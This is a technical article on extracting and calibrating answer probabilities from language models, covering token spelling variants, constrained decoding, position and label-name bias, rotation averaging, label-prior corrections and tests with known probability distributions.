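A tokenizer can have more than one token for the letter D. In Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and "D" with a space in front is token 423. If a prompt ends in "Answer:", the software can add a space and read the probability of the plain letter, or add nothing and read the probability of the letter with a space in front. Both methods appear in published studies and evaluation packages.

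*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions on 15 models. On MMLU, reading the letter with its space raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 61.5% to 63.9% and cut its ECE from 0.026 to 0.005. The largest gain, just over 11 percentage points, was for a 72-billion-parameter model on another benchmark, HellaSwag. The convention also changed which model ranked first on MMLU. With the plain letter, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9%, and with the space Qwen led by 83.2% to 82.6%. Calibration usually improved too, but the ECE of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct rose from 0.039 to 0.049. A natural explanation for the gains is that "Answer: D" in ordinary text normally ends in the token that joins the space and the letter, so the model has learned to give that token a higher probability.

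When a chat template leaves out the final space or line break, the most probable next token may be the space itself. This often happened with Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B, two models that Guo and colleagues tested. Adding a space to each label does not reliably fix the problem. On a task where models rate a summary from 1 to 5, it raised Qwen3-4B's answer mass from 0.00001 to 0.994, but all five labels then began with the same space token, so a readout of the first token gave every rating the same score. A high answer mass is therefore useful only if the labels begin with different tokens.

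Words such as "yes" have even more spellings than letters do. Suppose that a model's probabilities include these:

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.10 |
| "Yes" with a leading space | 0.30 |
| "yes" | 0.10 |
| "No" | 0.32 |
| "No" with a leading space | 0.03 |

Comparing only "Yes" with "No" gives yes a renormalised probability of 0.24. Taking the most probable spelling on each side gives 0.48, and adding up all the spellings gives 0.59, which changes the answer from no to yes. Addition is correct if every spelling would count as the same reply, because only one of them can be the next token, so their probabilities add. Pasa, Najjar and colleagues (2026), in *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, added the probabilities of five spellings of "True" and five of "False" in a system that checks statements about images. They didn't run the system without this pooling, so its good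 results don't show how much the pooling helped.

Replacing words with letters avoids the spelling problem but can create a worse one in small models. Zeng, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, asked vision-language models questions such as "Is there a couch in the image?" They read the answer either from the words "yes" and "no" or, after listing "A. yes" and "B. no" as options, from the letters A and B. For one picture without a couch, the 256-million-parameter model SmolVLM gave "yes" a probability of 0.001 when they read the words and 0.882 when they read the letters. Over 500 questions, its accuracy fell from 71.8% with words to 51.6% with letters, and its ECE rose from 0.22 to 0.41. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL, which has 3 billion parameters, changed little, from 85.2% with words to 87.0% with letters.

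Average accuracy can hide such changes. On 104 questions about charts, switching the 500-million-parameter SmolVLM from words to letters changed 40 answers from wrong to right and 39 from right to wrong, for a net gain of one correct answer.

### How constrained decoding forces an answer

Software that must return a valid label often uses constrained decoding. Before the model picks its next token, the software masks every disallowed token by setting its logit to minus infinity. Softmax then gives those tokens a probability of 0 and divides all the probability among the allowed ones. With single-token labels, this is the same calculation as the letter readout's renormalisation, so the model with only 0.6% of its probability on the four letters will still print only "A".

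Some interfaces report log probabilities from before the mask and others from after it. After masking, the probabilities of the allowed tokens always add up to 1, so a developer who wants the answer mass needs the values from before the mask.

Labels of several tokens behave differently, because the mask is applied separately at each step. Suppose the two options are "account closed" and "billing", and that each word is a token. The model gives "account" 0.10 and "billing" 0.08, but after "account" it gives "closed" only 0.05. The probability of "account closed" is therefore 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, so comparing whole labels favors "billing" with 94%. Masking step by step compares 0.10 with 0.08 and chooses "account" with 56%. "Closed" is then the only allowed continuation, so its probability rises from 0.05 to 1.

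### When the letter and the written reply disagree

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, found that the letter with the highest first-token probability was often not the answer a chat model went on to write. They tested six instruction-tuned models, using a trained classifier to extract the choice from each written reply. On MMLU, when told to give only a single letter, Llama 2 7B wrote an answer that differed from its most probable letter on 51.4% of questions, and Mixtral 8x7B did so on 9.0%. Llama 2's accuracy was 41.0% when scored by its written replies and 34.9% when scored by its first token. On survey questions about public issues, its disagreement rate reached 66.2%.

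Refusals explained part of the difference, because the letter readout still returns an option when a model is about to decline and gives little probability to any of them. The example in the prompt explained another part. When it showed an answer in the form "Answer: C", the first-token readout of Llama 2 70B gave C about 85% of the time, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were more robust than first-token letters to changes in the prompt, except for a Mistral model whose letters and text agreed and were about equally robust.

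Later work suggests that much of the disagreement came from reading the letter too early. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) started each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and read the letter after that. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, the accuracy gains for the eight models ranged from 1.8 to 25.9 percentage points, with the largest for Gemma-2-9B. On MMLU, that model rose from 33.9% to 72.1%. An explicit instruction in the prompt alone raised it to 70.2%, so a developer who can't edit the start of the reply can get much of the benefit that way. Calibration also improved across the models.

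The answer stem also deals with a problem that answer mass can't detect. In "A possible answer could be C", the first token matches an allowed label but is actually an article, so the answer mass would be high even though the readout would be wrong.

The disagreement can disappear when newer models are simply asked for a letter. Guo and colleagues had three Qwen3 models answer 240 reading questions, and in every case where they could extract a written answer, it matched the most probable letter. In their forecasting experiment, the disagreement returned when the prompt contained a competing instruction.

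Scoring software can make the same mistake with finished text. One of the prompts in Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit asked models to think step by step and give the letter on the last line, but the scorer looked mainly at the first character of the reply. Replies began with words like "The" or "Looking", so the scorer marked most of them wrong. Apparent accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell by 72% to 88%, and all five models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing:

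| Model | Other prompts | First character | Text search | Forced letter after the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.751 | 0.098 | 0.712 | 0.732 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.842 | 0.180 | 0.848 | 0.862 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.705 | 0.198 | 0.758 | 0.786 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.783 | 0.128 | 0.748 | 0.766 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.897 | 0.104 | 0.710 | 0.896 |

Karmakar and Chatterjee tried two ways of recovering the lost accuracy from the same replies. Searching the text for phrases such as "the correct answer is B" recovered 93.8% of it on average. Adding "Final answer:" after the reasoning and using constrained decoding to force one letter recovered 102.7%. The figure can exceed 100% because two models did better with reasoning than their average on the other prompts. The text search did worst on Qwen-2.5-7B, which sometimes repeated a letter until it reached the length limit.

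Accuracy below chance at least shows the researcher that something is broken. A letter readout at the start of the same replies would have returned a valid option every time, making the fault harder to notice.

In longer structured replies, it also matters which tokens are read. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, averaged the log probabilities of a small model's tokens to predict whether its answers were right, mostly on reading-comprehension questions. The AUROC was 0.80 when they averaged over the answer field alone and 0.64 when they averaged over the whole output, which also contained formatting and a longer explanation.

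### A letter read after written reasoning

Forcing a letter after the reasoning repairs the accuracy score, but it changes the meaning of the letter's probability, which is now conditional on everything the model has just written. If the reasoning ends with "so this is a billing problem", A will have a probability close to 1 whether or not the reasoning is sound. The uncertainty hasn't gone away. It has moved to the question of which reasoning the model happened to write. For a question $q$ and possible reasoning texts $r$,

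$$P(\text{A}\mid q)=\sum_{r}P(r\mid q)\,P(\text{A}\mid q,r)$$

Suppose a model concludes in 70% of its reasoning texts that a ticket belongs to billing (A) and in 30% that it belongs to technical, and always gives the matching letter a probability of 0.99. Every run will then show a confidence of 0.99, including those that choose technical. Averaged over all runs, the probability of A is about 0.70.

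Measurements on current models show this saturation. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *System1-Arena*, read letter probabilities from open models with different limits on reasoning length, over 87 kinds of decision. For Qwen3.8-27B the results were:

| | No reasoning | Up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.2% | 75.6% |
| Mean top probability | 81.4% | 97.4% |
| Brier score (0 to 2, lower is better) | 0.391 | 0.430 |

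Reasoning made the model more accurate but raised its confidence three times as much as its accuracy, so the gap between the two grew from 11 to 22 percentage points. For some models, very short reasoning was worse than none. DiffusionGemma's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 56.3% when its reasoning was limited to 128 tokens.

An earlier comparison, *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025), found the same rise in confidence, which was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. Calibration got worse for most of the models tested. In *Mind the Gap*, however, reasoning raised the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.005 to 0.038, which is still low, and its accuracy from 63.9% to 70.1%.

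One cause is that the answer is often settled long before the reasoning ends. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) asked five models for trial answers as they reasoned and found that 41% to 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the model had first reached its final answer. The letter readout then comes after a long stretch of text that checks and restates that answer. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) had vision-language models answer, reason further and answer again with the earlier text still in context. After one such round, the probability of the answer rose close to 1. On a visual question-answering benchmark, confidence tended to be higher when the reasoning mentioned the predicted answer more often, even if that answer was wrong.

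Saturation doesn't require reasoning, though. Chen and colleagues read Gemma-4-31B without any, and its top probability was at least 0.999 on 87% of questions, while its accuracy was 73.9%. Even if it had been wrong on all the remaining 13%, roughly half of its errors would have come with a confidence of 0.999 or more. (The estimate is rough because the accuracy figure gives each task equal weight.)

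Sampling several reasoning texts and counting how often they reach the same letter recovers some of the hidden uncertainty, but it requires several runs. Lucky guesses limit how well any such signal can work. A model that knows the answers to 47% of four-option questions and guesses the rest will be right on about 60%. About 22% of its right answers are then lucky guesses, which look just like its wrong ones, so the best possible AUROC is 0.89. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), agreement between samples fell further below the best possible AUROC with reasoning than without it in all four comparisons. But the advantage for models without reasoning appeared on only three of five datasets, and one way of averaging the results put the reasoning models very slightly ahead.

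## Experiments that reorder or rename the options

Suppose a ticket could go equally well to billing or technical, and the model's scores for the two teams' content are equal. Suppose also that the model adds 1.5 to the logit of whichever option comes first in the list. If billing comes first, softmax gives it

$$\frac{e^{1.5}}{e^{1.5}+1}=0.82$$

and technical gets 0.18. If technical comes first, technical gets the 0.82. Each answer on its own looks fairly decisive, with a margin of 0.64, but the ticket is a tie that the order of the list has settled. This preference for a place in the list is called position bias.

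A second reading with the options in the opposite order reveals the bias, which a single reading can't do, and averaging the log probabilities from the two readings removes it. The logarithms of billing's two probabilities are −0.20 and −1.70, which average −0.95. Technical has the same average, so renormalising gives each team a probability of 0.50.

Averaging the ordinary probabilities would also give 0.50 here, but only because the content is tied. If the content favours billing by 1 logit, billing's probability without the bias should be 0.73. With the bias, the two orders give it 0.92 and 0.38. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and renormalising recovers 0.73, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.65.

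### How rotations cancel the bias

Twenty options have more than two quintillion possible orders, but twenty of those orders are enough. A cyclic rotation moves every option one place along and brings the last one round to the front, so after $k$ rotations each of the $k$ options has occupied each position once. Zhang and colleagues use these rotations in AnyJev and prove that they work if the bias is additive. Let $c_i$ be the content score of option $i$ and $b_j$ the bonus for position $j$. In rotation $t$, where option $i$ stands at position $j(t,i)$, its log probability is

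$$\ln q_t(i)=c_i+b_{j(t,i)}-\ln Z_t$$

where $Z_t$ is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Averaging over all the rotations gives

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t}\ln q_t(i)=c_i+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j}b_j-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t}\ln Z_t$$

The last two terms are the same for every option, so they cancel in the softmax, leaving the probabilities that the content scores alone would give. The letters stay with the positions while the options move, so $b_j$ also includes any preference for a letter itself, such as A. The bonuses may differ between questions but must stay the same across the rotations of a single question.

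Real models satisfy this assumption only approximately. If it held exactly, reversing the caller's list would never change the averaged answer, but in AnyJev's tests with twenty options, reversal changed 14% to 18% of answers. One likely reason is that how the model processes each option depends on the options before it, and rotations usually keep the same neighbours together. For example, billing comes just before technical in all but one rotation.

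Zhang and colleagues tried to remove this dependence by hiding the options from one another inside the model. On an 18-option routing question, accuracy fell to 0.092, compared with 0.633 for the rotation average and 0.056 for random guessing. The model evidently needs to compare the options. Sorting the list alphabetically before rotating it would give every caller the same answer, but each option would keep the same neighbours, which could still bias that answer.

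With two options, the rotations cover every possible order, so the average can't depend on the caller's order. In AnyJev's two-option task, the share of answers that changed on reversal fell from 0.18 to 0. Averaging guarantees this result, so it isn't evidence that the bias is additive.

### Earlier corrections

The first widely used correction, from *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), dealt with label words. The researchers showed GPT-3 a few film reviews marked Positive or Negative, then read the probabilities of the two words for a new review. Reordering the same four examples could move the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter version from 54% to 93%. The model favoured labels that were frequent in the examples, near the end of the prompt or common in its training text.

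A label prior is a model's tendency to favour one label whatever the input. To measure it, Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with "N/A", which should get 50% for each label. With one prompt, it got 61.8% for Positive. Their correction divides each label's probability by its probability for such content-free inputs. A review with 0.60 for Positive then scores 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for Positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for Negative, so the answer changes to Negative. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Although the paper's title uses the word "calibrate", a footnote distinguishes the procedure from calibration in the statistical sense. It corrects for a bias toward one label but doesn't make confidence match accuracy.

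The placeholder "N/A" can itself favour one answer. One benchmark asks whether a sentence answers a question, and when "N/A" replaces both, the matching texts push the model towards yes. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) found in *Batch Calibration* that the content-free correction cut the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S on this task from 81.2% to 56.9%. They instead estimated the label prior by averaging the model's scores over a batch of real, unlabelled inputs. About ten inputs were enough for strong results. This method raised mean accuracy over 13 tasks from 66.2% to 74.4% for PaLM 2-S and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the larger PaLM 2-L, although PaLM 2-L lost about three points on two paraphrase tasks.

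*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models by moving the right answers to different letters. Llama-30B scored 53.1% on MMLU with the original order, 68.2% when every right answer was at A, and 41.2% when every right answer was at D. Telling GPT-3.5 that the options had been shuffled and that it should consider them fairly did not reduce the bias.

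Their own method, PriDe, uses the same rotations but averages the log probabilities by letter instead of by option. Each option appears under every letter, so the effect of content cancels out and the model's preference for each letter remains. Software can estimate this prior on a few questions and divide it out of the answer probabilities for the rest. If it rotates 5% of four-option questions and runs the others once, it averages 1.15 passes per question. The answers that PriDe changed were mostly near ties in which the model had low confidence, and the new answer was usually among the original top two.

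Researchers disagree about whether an option's letter or its position matters more. Zheng and colleagues measured how much GPT-3.5's success at recognising right answers varied with the letter. The spread on MMLU was 5.5 points normally, 5.1 after they shuffled the letters among the positions, and 1.0 after they removed the letters, so they attributed the bias mainly to the letters. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, compared reversing the letters with reversing the order of the options while keeping each option's letter. For GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Gemini Pro, reversing the order changed more answers in 17 of 18 comparisons. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) also found that position had the stronger influence on answers to legal questions. A developer who averages over rotations of the options doesn't need to know which effect is larger, because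 the average cancels both.

### AnyJev's experiments

Zhang and colleagues applied rotation averaging to eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. One task was to sort bank customers' messages into twenty intents, and the other was to match posts to twenty internet newsgroups. Each model answered 300 questions per task. The averages over the eleven models were:

| | Banking intents | Newsgroups |
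|---|---|---|
| Answers that change on reversal, one reading | 0.328 | 0.334 |
| The same after averaging rotations | 0.138 | 0.183 |
| Accuracy, one reading | 0.665 | 0.609 |
| Accuracy after averaging rotations | 0.737 | 0.668 |
| ECE, one reading | 0.251 | 0.276 |
| ECE after rotations and a label-prior correction | 0.223 | 0.285 |

Reversing the list changed a third of the answers when the software read each question once, so a decisive letter from a single reading of a twenty-item list is somewhat suspect. Averaging lowered this share and raised accuracy for all eleven models on both tasks. If each model had an independent 50% chance of improving in accuracy, the probability of all eleven improving would be about 1 in 2,000.

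One small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, accounts for much of the average accuracy gains of 7.2 points on banking and 5.9 on newsgroups. It changed 87% of its banking answers when the options were reversed, and averaging raised its accuracy from 0.407 to 0.667 on banking and from 0.257 to 0.610 on newsgroups. The other ten models gained an average of 5.4 points on banking and 3.0 on newsgroups. Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose answers depended least on option order before averaging, gained 2.7 and 0.6 points.

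Accuracy rises little or not at all on shorter lists. On 213 questions from the benchmark JevBench, which have 3.6 options on average, eight models together gained 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 1.8. On the test set of BEV Decision Mix, a collection of 46,320 decisions with two to ten options, accuracy rose from 67.85% to 68.01% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 67.03% to 67.59% for Qwen3-32B. Wei and colleagues had found larger gains with short lists on an older model, GPT-3.5. Multiplying its probabilities from two opposite orders, which picks the same option as averaging their logarithms, raised its accuracy by 2.3 to 4.6 points on six benchmarks.

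Across four combinations of model and task, averaging over rotations was 0.3 to 2.3 points less accurate than the best single rotation and 3.5 to 9.3 points more accurate than the worst. Averaging is useful because a developer without labelled examples can't know which order is best.

A model may give the same answer when the options are reversed and still be wrong. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a study of 41 model checkpoints on 12 benchmarks, averaging results over each order and its reverse made answers more consistent, partly because models consistently chose the same wrong option. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested models that grade texts on a five-point scale. Balancing the order of the grades detectably improved agreement with human graders in 8 of 12 cases and never detectably reduced it. The improvements were mainly in the models with the strongest position bias.

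Averaging hardly changed calibration error in AnyJev's tests, lowering it slightly on one task and raising it slightly on the other. The derivation suggests this is because averaging removes the position bonuses but doesn't bring the content scores closer together when they are too far apart for the model's real accuracy. Fitting a temperature to labelled examples reduced the error far more.

### The cost of extra readings

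Averaging over every rotation of twenty options takes twenty passes through the model instead of one. Existing serving software can already reuse some of the computation, because the prompts share most of their text. Zhang and colleagues found that packing all the rotations into one pass was only 1.2 times as fast as this reuse, so they looked for a way to use fewer rotations.

AnyJev starts with rotations that are far apart, such as the original order and one shifted by half the list, because neighbouring rotations are nearly the same prompt. It takes at least two readings and stops once the log-odds margin is large enough. Stopping on this margin met the 1% disagreement target in all four tests, while stopping on the ordinary margin met it in two.

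On the 18-option routing question, early stopping used an average of 7.3 readings and raised the speed on one graphics processor from 16.7 to 37.2 decisions per second. The early answer differed from the full average's answer on 4 of 300 new inputs, or 1.3%. This is slightly above the 1% target, but the sample is too small to show that the true rate exceeds it.

Zhang and colleagues chose and checked this threshold on the same inputs, which makes a threshold look safer than it is. When they used separate inputs, the threshold for the same model and task rose from 6 to 10.25 on the log-odds scale, or from odds of about 400:1 to about 28,000:1. The software then needed 10.6 of the 18 readings. With 300 inputs, a check of a 1% target succeeds only if there are no disagreements. With one disagreement, it needs about 500 inputs.

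### When dividing out a label prior does harm

Content-free and batch corrections can make good answers worse because they treat an uneven average as a bias. Suppose 90% of a help desk's tickets belong to billing and the rest to technical. A well-calibrated model will give billing an average probability of 0.90. If it gives billing 0.80 on one ticket, the batch correction computes 0.80/0.90 = 0.89 for billing and 0.20/0.10 = 2 for technical, which renormalise to 0.31 and 0.69. The correction changes a sound answer to a wrong one because it assumes that the two teams receive equal numbers of tickets.

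*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) names this assumption as the main limitation of its own, related method. Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models*, replace the assumption with the class frequencies that the developer expects:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y)\propto p(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\bar p(y)}$$

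Here $\bar p(y)$ is the model's average probability for label $y$ over real inputs, and $\pi(y)$ is how often $y$ is the right answer. In the example both are 0.90 for billing, so the ticket's billing probability stays at 0.80. If the model's average were 0.97, that probability would drop to 0.53, a reasonable correction for a model that overuses billing. The developer needs a decent estimate of $\pi(y)$, but not a label for each ticket.

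AnyJev's results show both outcomes. On the two twenty-option tasks, a batch correction on top of the rotations raised accuracy by another 1.5 and 0.7 points. On BEV Decision Mix it lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 68.0% to 65.0% and that of Qwen3-32B from 67.6% to 65.6%. The loss for the smaller model was largest on yes/no questions:

| Qwen3.5-9B with rotation averaging | Yes/no questions | Choices among 2 to 10 options |
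|---|---|---|
| No label-prior correction | 81.4% | 67.7% |
| Batch correction at three-quarters strength | 74.6% | 66.4% |
| Batch correction at full strength | 70.7% | 63.7% |
| Content-free correction at full strength | 60.7% | 68.6% |

Always giving each question's most common answer would be right on 73.6% of the yes/no decisions, so the true answers are far from balanced. At full strength, the batch correction left the model less accurate than that rule. At three-quarters strength, it reduced the model's average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.049 to 0.042 but also lowered accuracy, so a lower ECE does not show that the correction suits the task.

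Rotation averaging avoids this problem because it compares readings of a single question and requires no assumption about how often each answer is right. It is therefore safer than a label-prior correction when the developer doesn't know those frequencies.

### Small biases in close decisions

A position bias changes the answer only if it is larger than the lead it works against. Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev to choose between two equally costly programmes, one that eliminated a single risk completely and one that prevented more harm overall. Jev chose the second programme in 99.6% of responses when it was last in the list and in 65.6% when it was first. Its mean probability moved only from 66.8% to 53.0%. On the log-odds scale those values are 0.70 and 0.12, so under the additive model the content lead is about 0.41 and the advantage of the last place about 0.29. (The figures are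 rough because they come from mean probabilities.)

In the well-known probability problem about a person's occupation, the right answer had a mean probability of 93.6% when it came first and 86.5% when it came last. By the same calculation, position shifted the log-odds by about 0.41 in either direction, more than in the choice between programmes. But the content favoured the right answer by about 2.3, so the order never changed the answer. Imperatrice and colleagues then wrote 30 new versions of the problem, and in two of them changing the order moved accuracy from 0% to 100%.

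The bias favoured the last position in the first case and the first position in the second, so no single position correction could fix both. Averaging over the two orders of each question could fix both, because it allows the bias to differ between questions.

Overall accuracy can hide these effects. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) tested Jev on 37 datasets, and according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), reordering the options left its accuracy stable. That result is compatible with a small bias. Jev scores 95% to 99% on several of those datasets, where the top option's lead is probably too large on most questions for a small bias to overturn. Changes from right to wrong can also offset changes from wrong to right.

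### Renaming the options

Rotation can't remove a preference for a name such as "yes", because the name moves with its option. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, measured this preference in three typed decision models: Jev, Laya and another open model, Open-Jev. Callers of these models can give each option a name and a definition. In a question about whether a record of an AI agent's work needs human review, "no" was defined as "No human attention is warranted" and "yes" as "A human should inspect this run."

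The researchers swapped the names and left the definitions alone, so that "yes" now stood for no human attention. The prompt stated the new meanings in full. A model that follows the definitions should keep choosing the same definition under its new name. The table shows how often each model switched to the other definition:

| Option names | Jev | Laya | Open-Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes/no | 32.5% | 76.9% | 19.5% |
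| false/true | 31.9% | 49.7% | 47.8% |
| 0/1 | 2.1% | 6.5% | 3.6% |
| A/B | 1.7% | 6.0% | 26.0% |

Jev and Laya answered 1,200 questions about invoices, agent records, security alerts and customer service, and Open-Jev answered those and 600 more. Jev's results vary slightly when it repeats a question, but at most 1.3% of its decisions changed between two identical runs, so this variation can't explain the 32.5%.

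The swap also lowered the AUROC, which measures how well the model's probabilities rank cases where the condition holds above cases where it doesn't. With yes/no names, Jev's AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.581, not far above chance. Laya's fell from 0.938 to 0.232, which means it mostly ranked the cases backwards, a problem that changing the threshold could not fix. Every answer was still a valid option, with probabilities that added up to 1.

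Tang and Zheng regard this failure as a new case of the known sensitivity to label wording. They also relay Sun and colleagues' suggestion that Open-Jev changed fewer yes/no answers than Laya because it scores an option by averaging over its whole text, in which the name is a small part. This is probably not the full explanation, because the two models changed nearly equally often with the false/true labels. Open-Jev was also much less accurate before the swap, and a model that tends to pick one definition regardless of the case will change few answers.

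The test shows that a decisive probability may come largely from an option's name. Few developers would define "yes" as no on purpose, but a less obvious mismatch between a name and its definition could have a smaller effect of the same kind. Neutral names are an easy precaution for yes/no questions. With random strings such as "xg6a6" as names, Jev changed only 2.0% of its answers after a swap. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the yes cases and on the no cases) before the swap was 71.5%, compared with 71.1% with the familiar pairs.

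Neutral names may reduce accuracy more when the list of options is longer. On 683 questions with three to sixteen options, replacing the original names with letters changed 52% of Laya's decisions and cut its accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%, although the definitions were unchanged. Giving each definition its neighbour's original name cut accuracy further, to 15.5%. For example, one question asked which number a short program would store. Laya gave the right definition, "The exact integer result is 0", a probability of 50.4% when it was named "0" and 19.9% when it was named "5". After the change, Laya chose the definition that gave the result as −17, now named "0". Sun and colleagues treat the results for these longer lists as only an indication, because Laya got nearly half of the questions wrong even with the original names.

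## Tests where the correct answer is itself a spread of probabilities

Nearly all the tests so far mark one option as right and count how often the model picks it. Such a test can't show whether the model's 0.97 on billing should have been 0.60, because the help desk sees one outcome per ticket and never learns the ticket's true probability. Calibration can't show this either, because it describes only groups of answers. To check one distribution directly, an experimenter needs a question whose answer probabilities are known, and the simplest example is the roll of a fair die.

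### Dice, marbles and identical options

A model predicting the roll of a fair die should give each face a probability of 16.7%. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, quotes a die test of Jev that a user posted as a GitHub issue. Jev chose face 1 in all 400 trials, with a mean probability of 82.9%, and was right in 19.0% of them.

The choices were fine. Any fixed guess should be right about 67 times in 400, and Jev was right 76 times, which is well within the range expected by chance. The error is that Jev gave its choices a probability five times too high. Its mean chance-corrected confidence is 0.79, when it should be 0.

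The test is narrow despite its 400 trials. Each roll is independent, so if the prompts were alike, the trials amount to one question repeated 400 times. Face 1 is also normally listed first, so the test would need to rotate the order of the faces to separate a bias toward the number 1 from a bias toward the first position. Islam calls it a stress test, not a benchmark of Jev overall.

An ordinary language model can be just as lopsided. Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025) describes a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles and has OpenAI's GPT-4o complete a sentence about which colour someone draws. Red should get a probability of 50.3%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. Kensho adds that one such result isn't necessarily bad, because the model's answers might even out in aggregate.

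A fair objection to both tests is that a prompt asking for a face or a colour is partly an instruction to name one, and training for the best answer can push nearly all the probability onto one option, as with the biased coin. The objection is weaker for Jev than for GPT-4o, because TypeSafe presents Jev's numbers as calibrated probabilities of being right. *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* (2024) avoids the question format by giving the model a text about a die throw and comparing its next-token probabilities for the continuation with the true ones. That removes the instruction to choose, but stories about dice may mention some faces more often than others.

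In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) used a test that needs no chance event. He gave three typed decision models a list of five copies of a correct option that differed only in position and a random ID, so each copy should get a probability of 0.20. The options were software tools, passages of text or articles of a human rights convention, and he tested every list in all five rotations.

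| Model | Mean gap between highest and lowest copy (tools / passages / articles) | Answers choosing the first copy |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 18 / 26 / 17 points | 36% / 66% / 10% |
| Liquid d1 | 77 / 69 / 37 points | 98% / 98% / 97% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 79 / 75 / 51 points | 98% / 98% / 76% |

Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions nearly always chose the first copy, so a decisive answer from either may be weak evidence about the options if several are equally good. Jev's choices were more even, and on the legal cases it chose the last copy 56% of the time. Its gaps between positions are much smaller than the gap in the die test, where face 1 averaged about 79 points more than the other faces, so position bias of this size probably doesn't explain the whole die result.

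### Problems with known probabilities

Dice are familiar, so a model may have habits about them. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, instead wrote 200 problems about a hidden label, A, B, C or D. In half of them the model had only the counts behind the draw. With counts of 36, 24, 22 and 18, for example, A has a probability of 0.36. The other half added a clue and its probability under each label, so the answer required Bayes' rule:

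$$p_k=\frac{\pi_k L_k}{\sum_j \pi_j L_j}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the probability of label $k$ before the clue, and $L_k$ is the probability of the clue if the label is $k$. If the clue has a probability of 0.2 under A, 0.6 under B and 0.3 under each of C and D, A's probability drops to 0.21 and B's rises to 0.43.

The errors below are in percentage points and concern the probability of the truly likeliest label:

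| Model | Chose likeliest label, counts only | Error | Chose likeliest label, with clue | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 100% | 53.8 | 67% | 28.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 98% | 2.9 | 46% | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no reasoning | 66% | 9.9 | 43% | 18.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 100% | 0.1 | 100% | 0.8 |

On the problems with counts only, Jev found the most likely label every time but gave it an average probability of 89.35%, when the true average was 35.60%. The 53.75-point difference equals the mean absolute error, so Jev never understated the probability. A model that always answered 25% would have been off by an average of 10.6 points.

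Yet on the ordinary questions in the same benchmark, Jev's ECE was 0.053, lower than any ordinary language model's. A low ECE on questions with one right answer therefore doesn't show that a model will spread its probability when the answer is a matter of chance.

The comparison with ordinary models needs care because they wrote their probabilities as text. A model can get 0.36 by dividing 36 by 100, and one that reasons first can do that division before it answers. The table doesn't show how Qwen would have done if its probabilities had been read from its letter choices.

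The format of the question also affects how close Jev's answers come to the true probability. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, built Sys1Cal-v1, a set of 365 prompts based on 92 probability problems, and asked Jev about each proposition in three ways. The average distance from the true probability was 0.082 for a yes/no question, 0.114 for a ten-level scale from "Completely false" to "Completely true", and 0.236 for a choice between the options False and True. Always answering 0.5 would score 0.25 if the true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, which is only slightly worse than the choice format.

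In the choice format, Jev's answers leaned towards True. Porcedda's explanation is that Jev behaves as if it had a third answer, "uncertain", which the two-option format leaves out before renormalising:

$$P_{\text{choice}}(\text{True})=\frac{\pi_T}{1-\pi_U}$$

If the hidden probabilities were 0.400 for true, 0.367 for uncertain and 0.233 for false, the choice format would return 0.400/0.633 = 0.632 for True. Reversing a fitted version of this formula cut the average error from 0.236 to 0.120, though Porcedda fitted and measured it on the same dataset. He also says that the fit doesn't prove that Jev has a hidden third value. A simpler explanation would be overconfidence combined with a bias toward the name "True" or toward the last option, which is True in his published example. Swapping and renaming the options would help distinguish these explanations.

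Wording also affected the results. When Porcedda presented the same problem as prose, a table or a list of counts, the results for two versions differed on average by 0.100 in the choice format and by 0.044 in the yes/no format.

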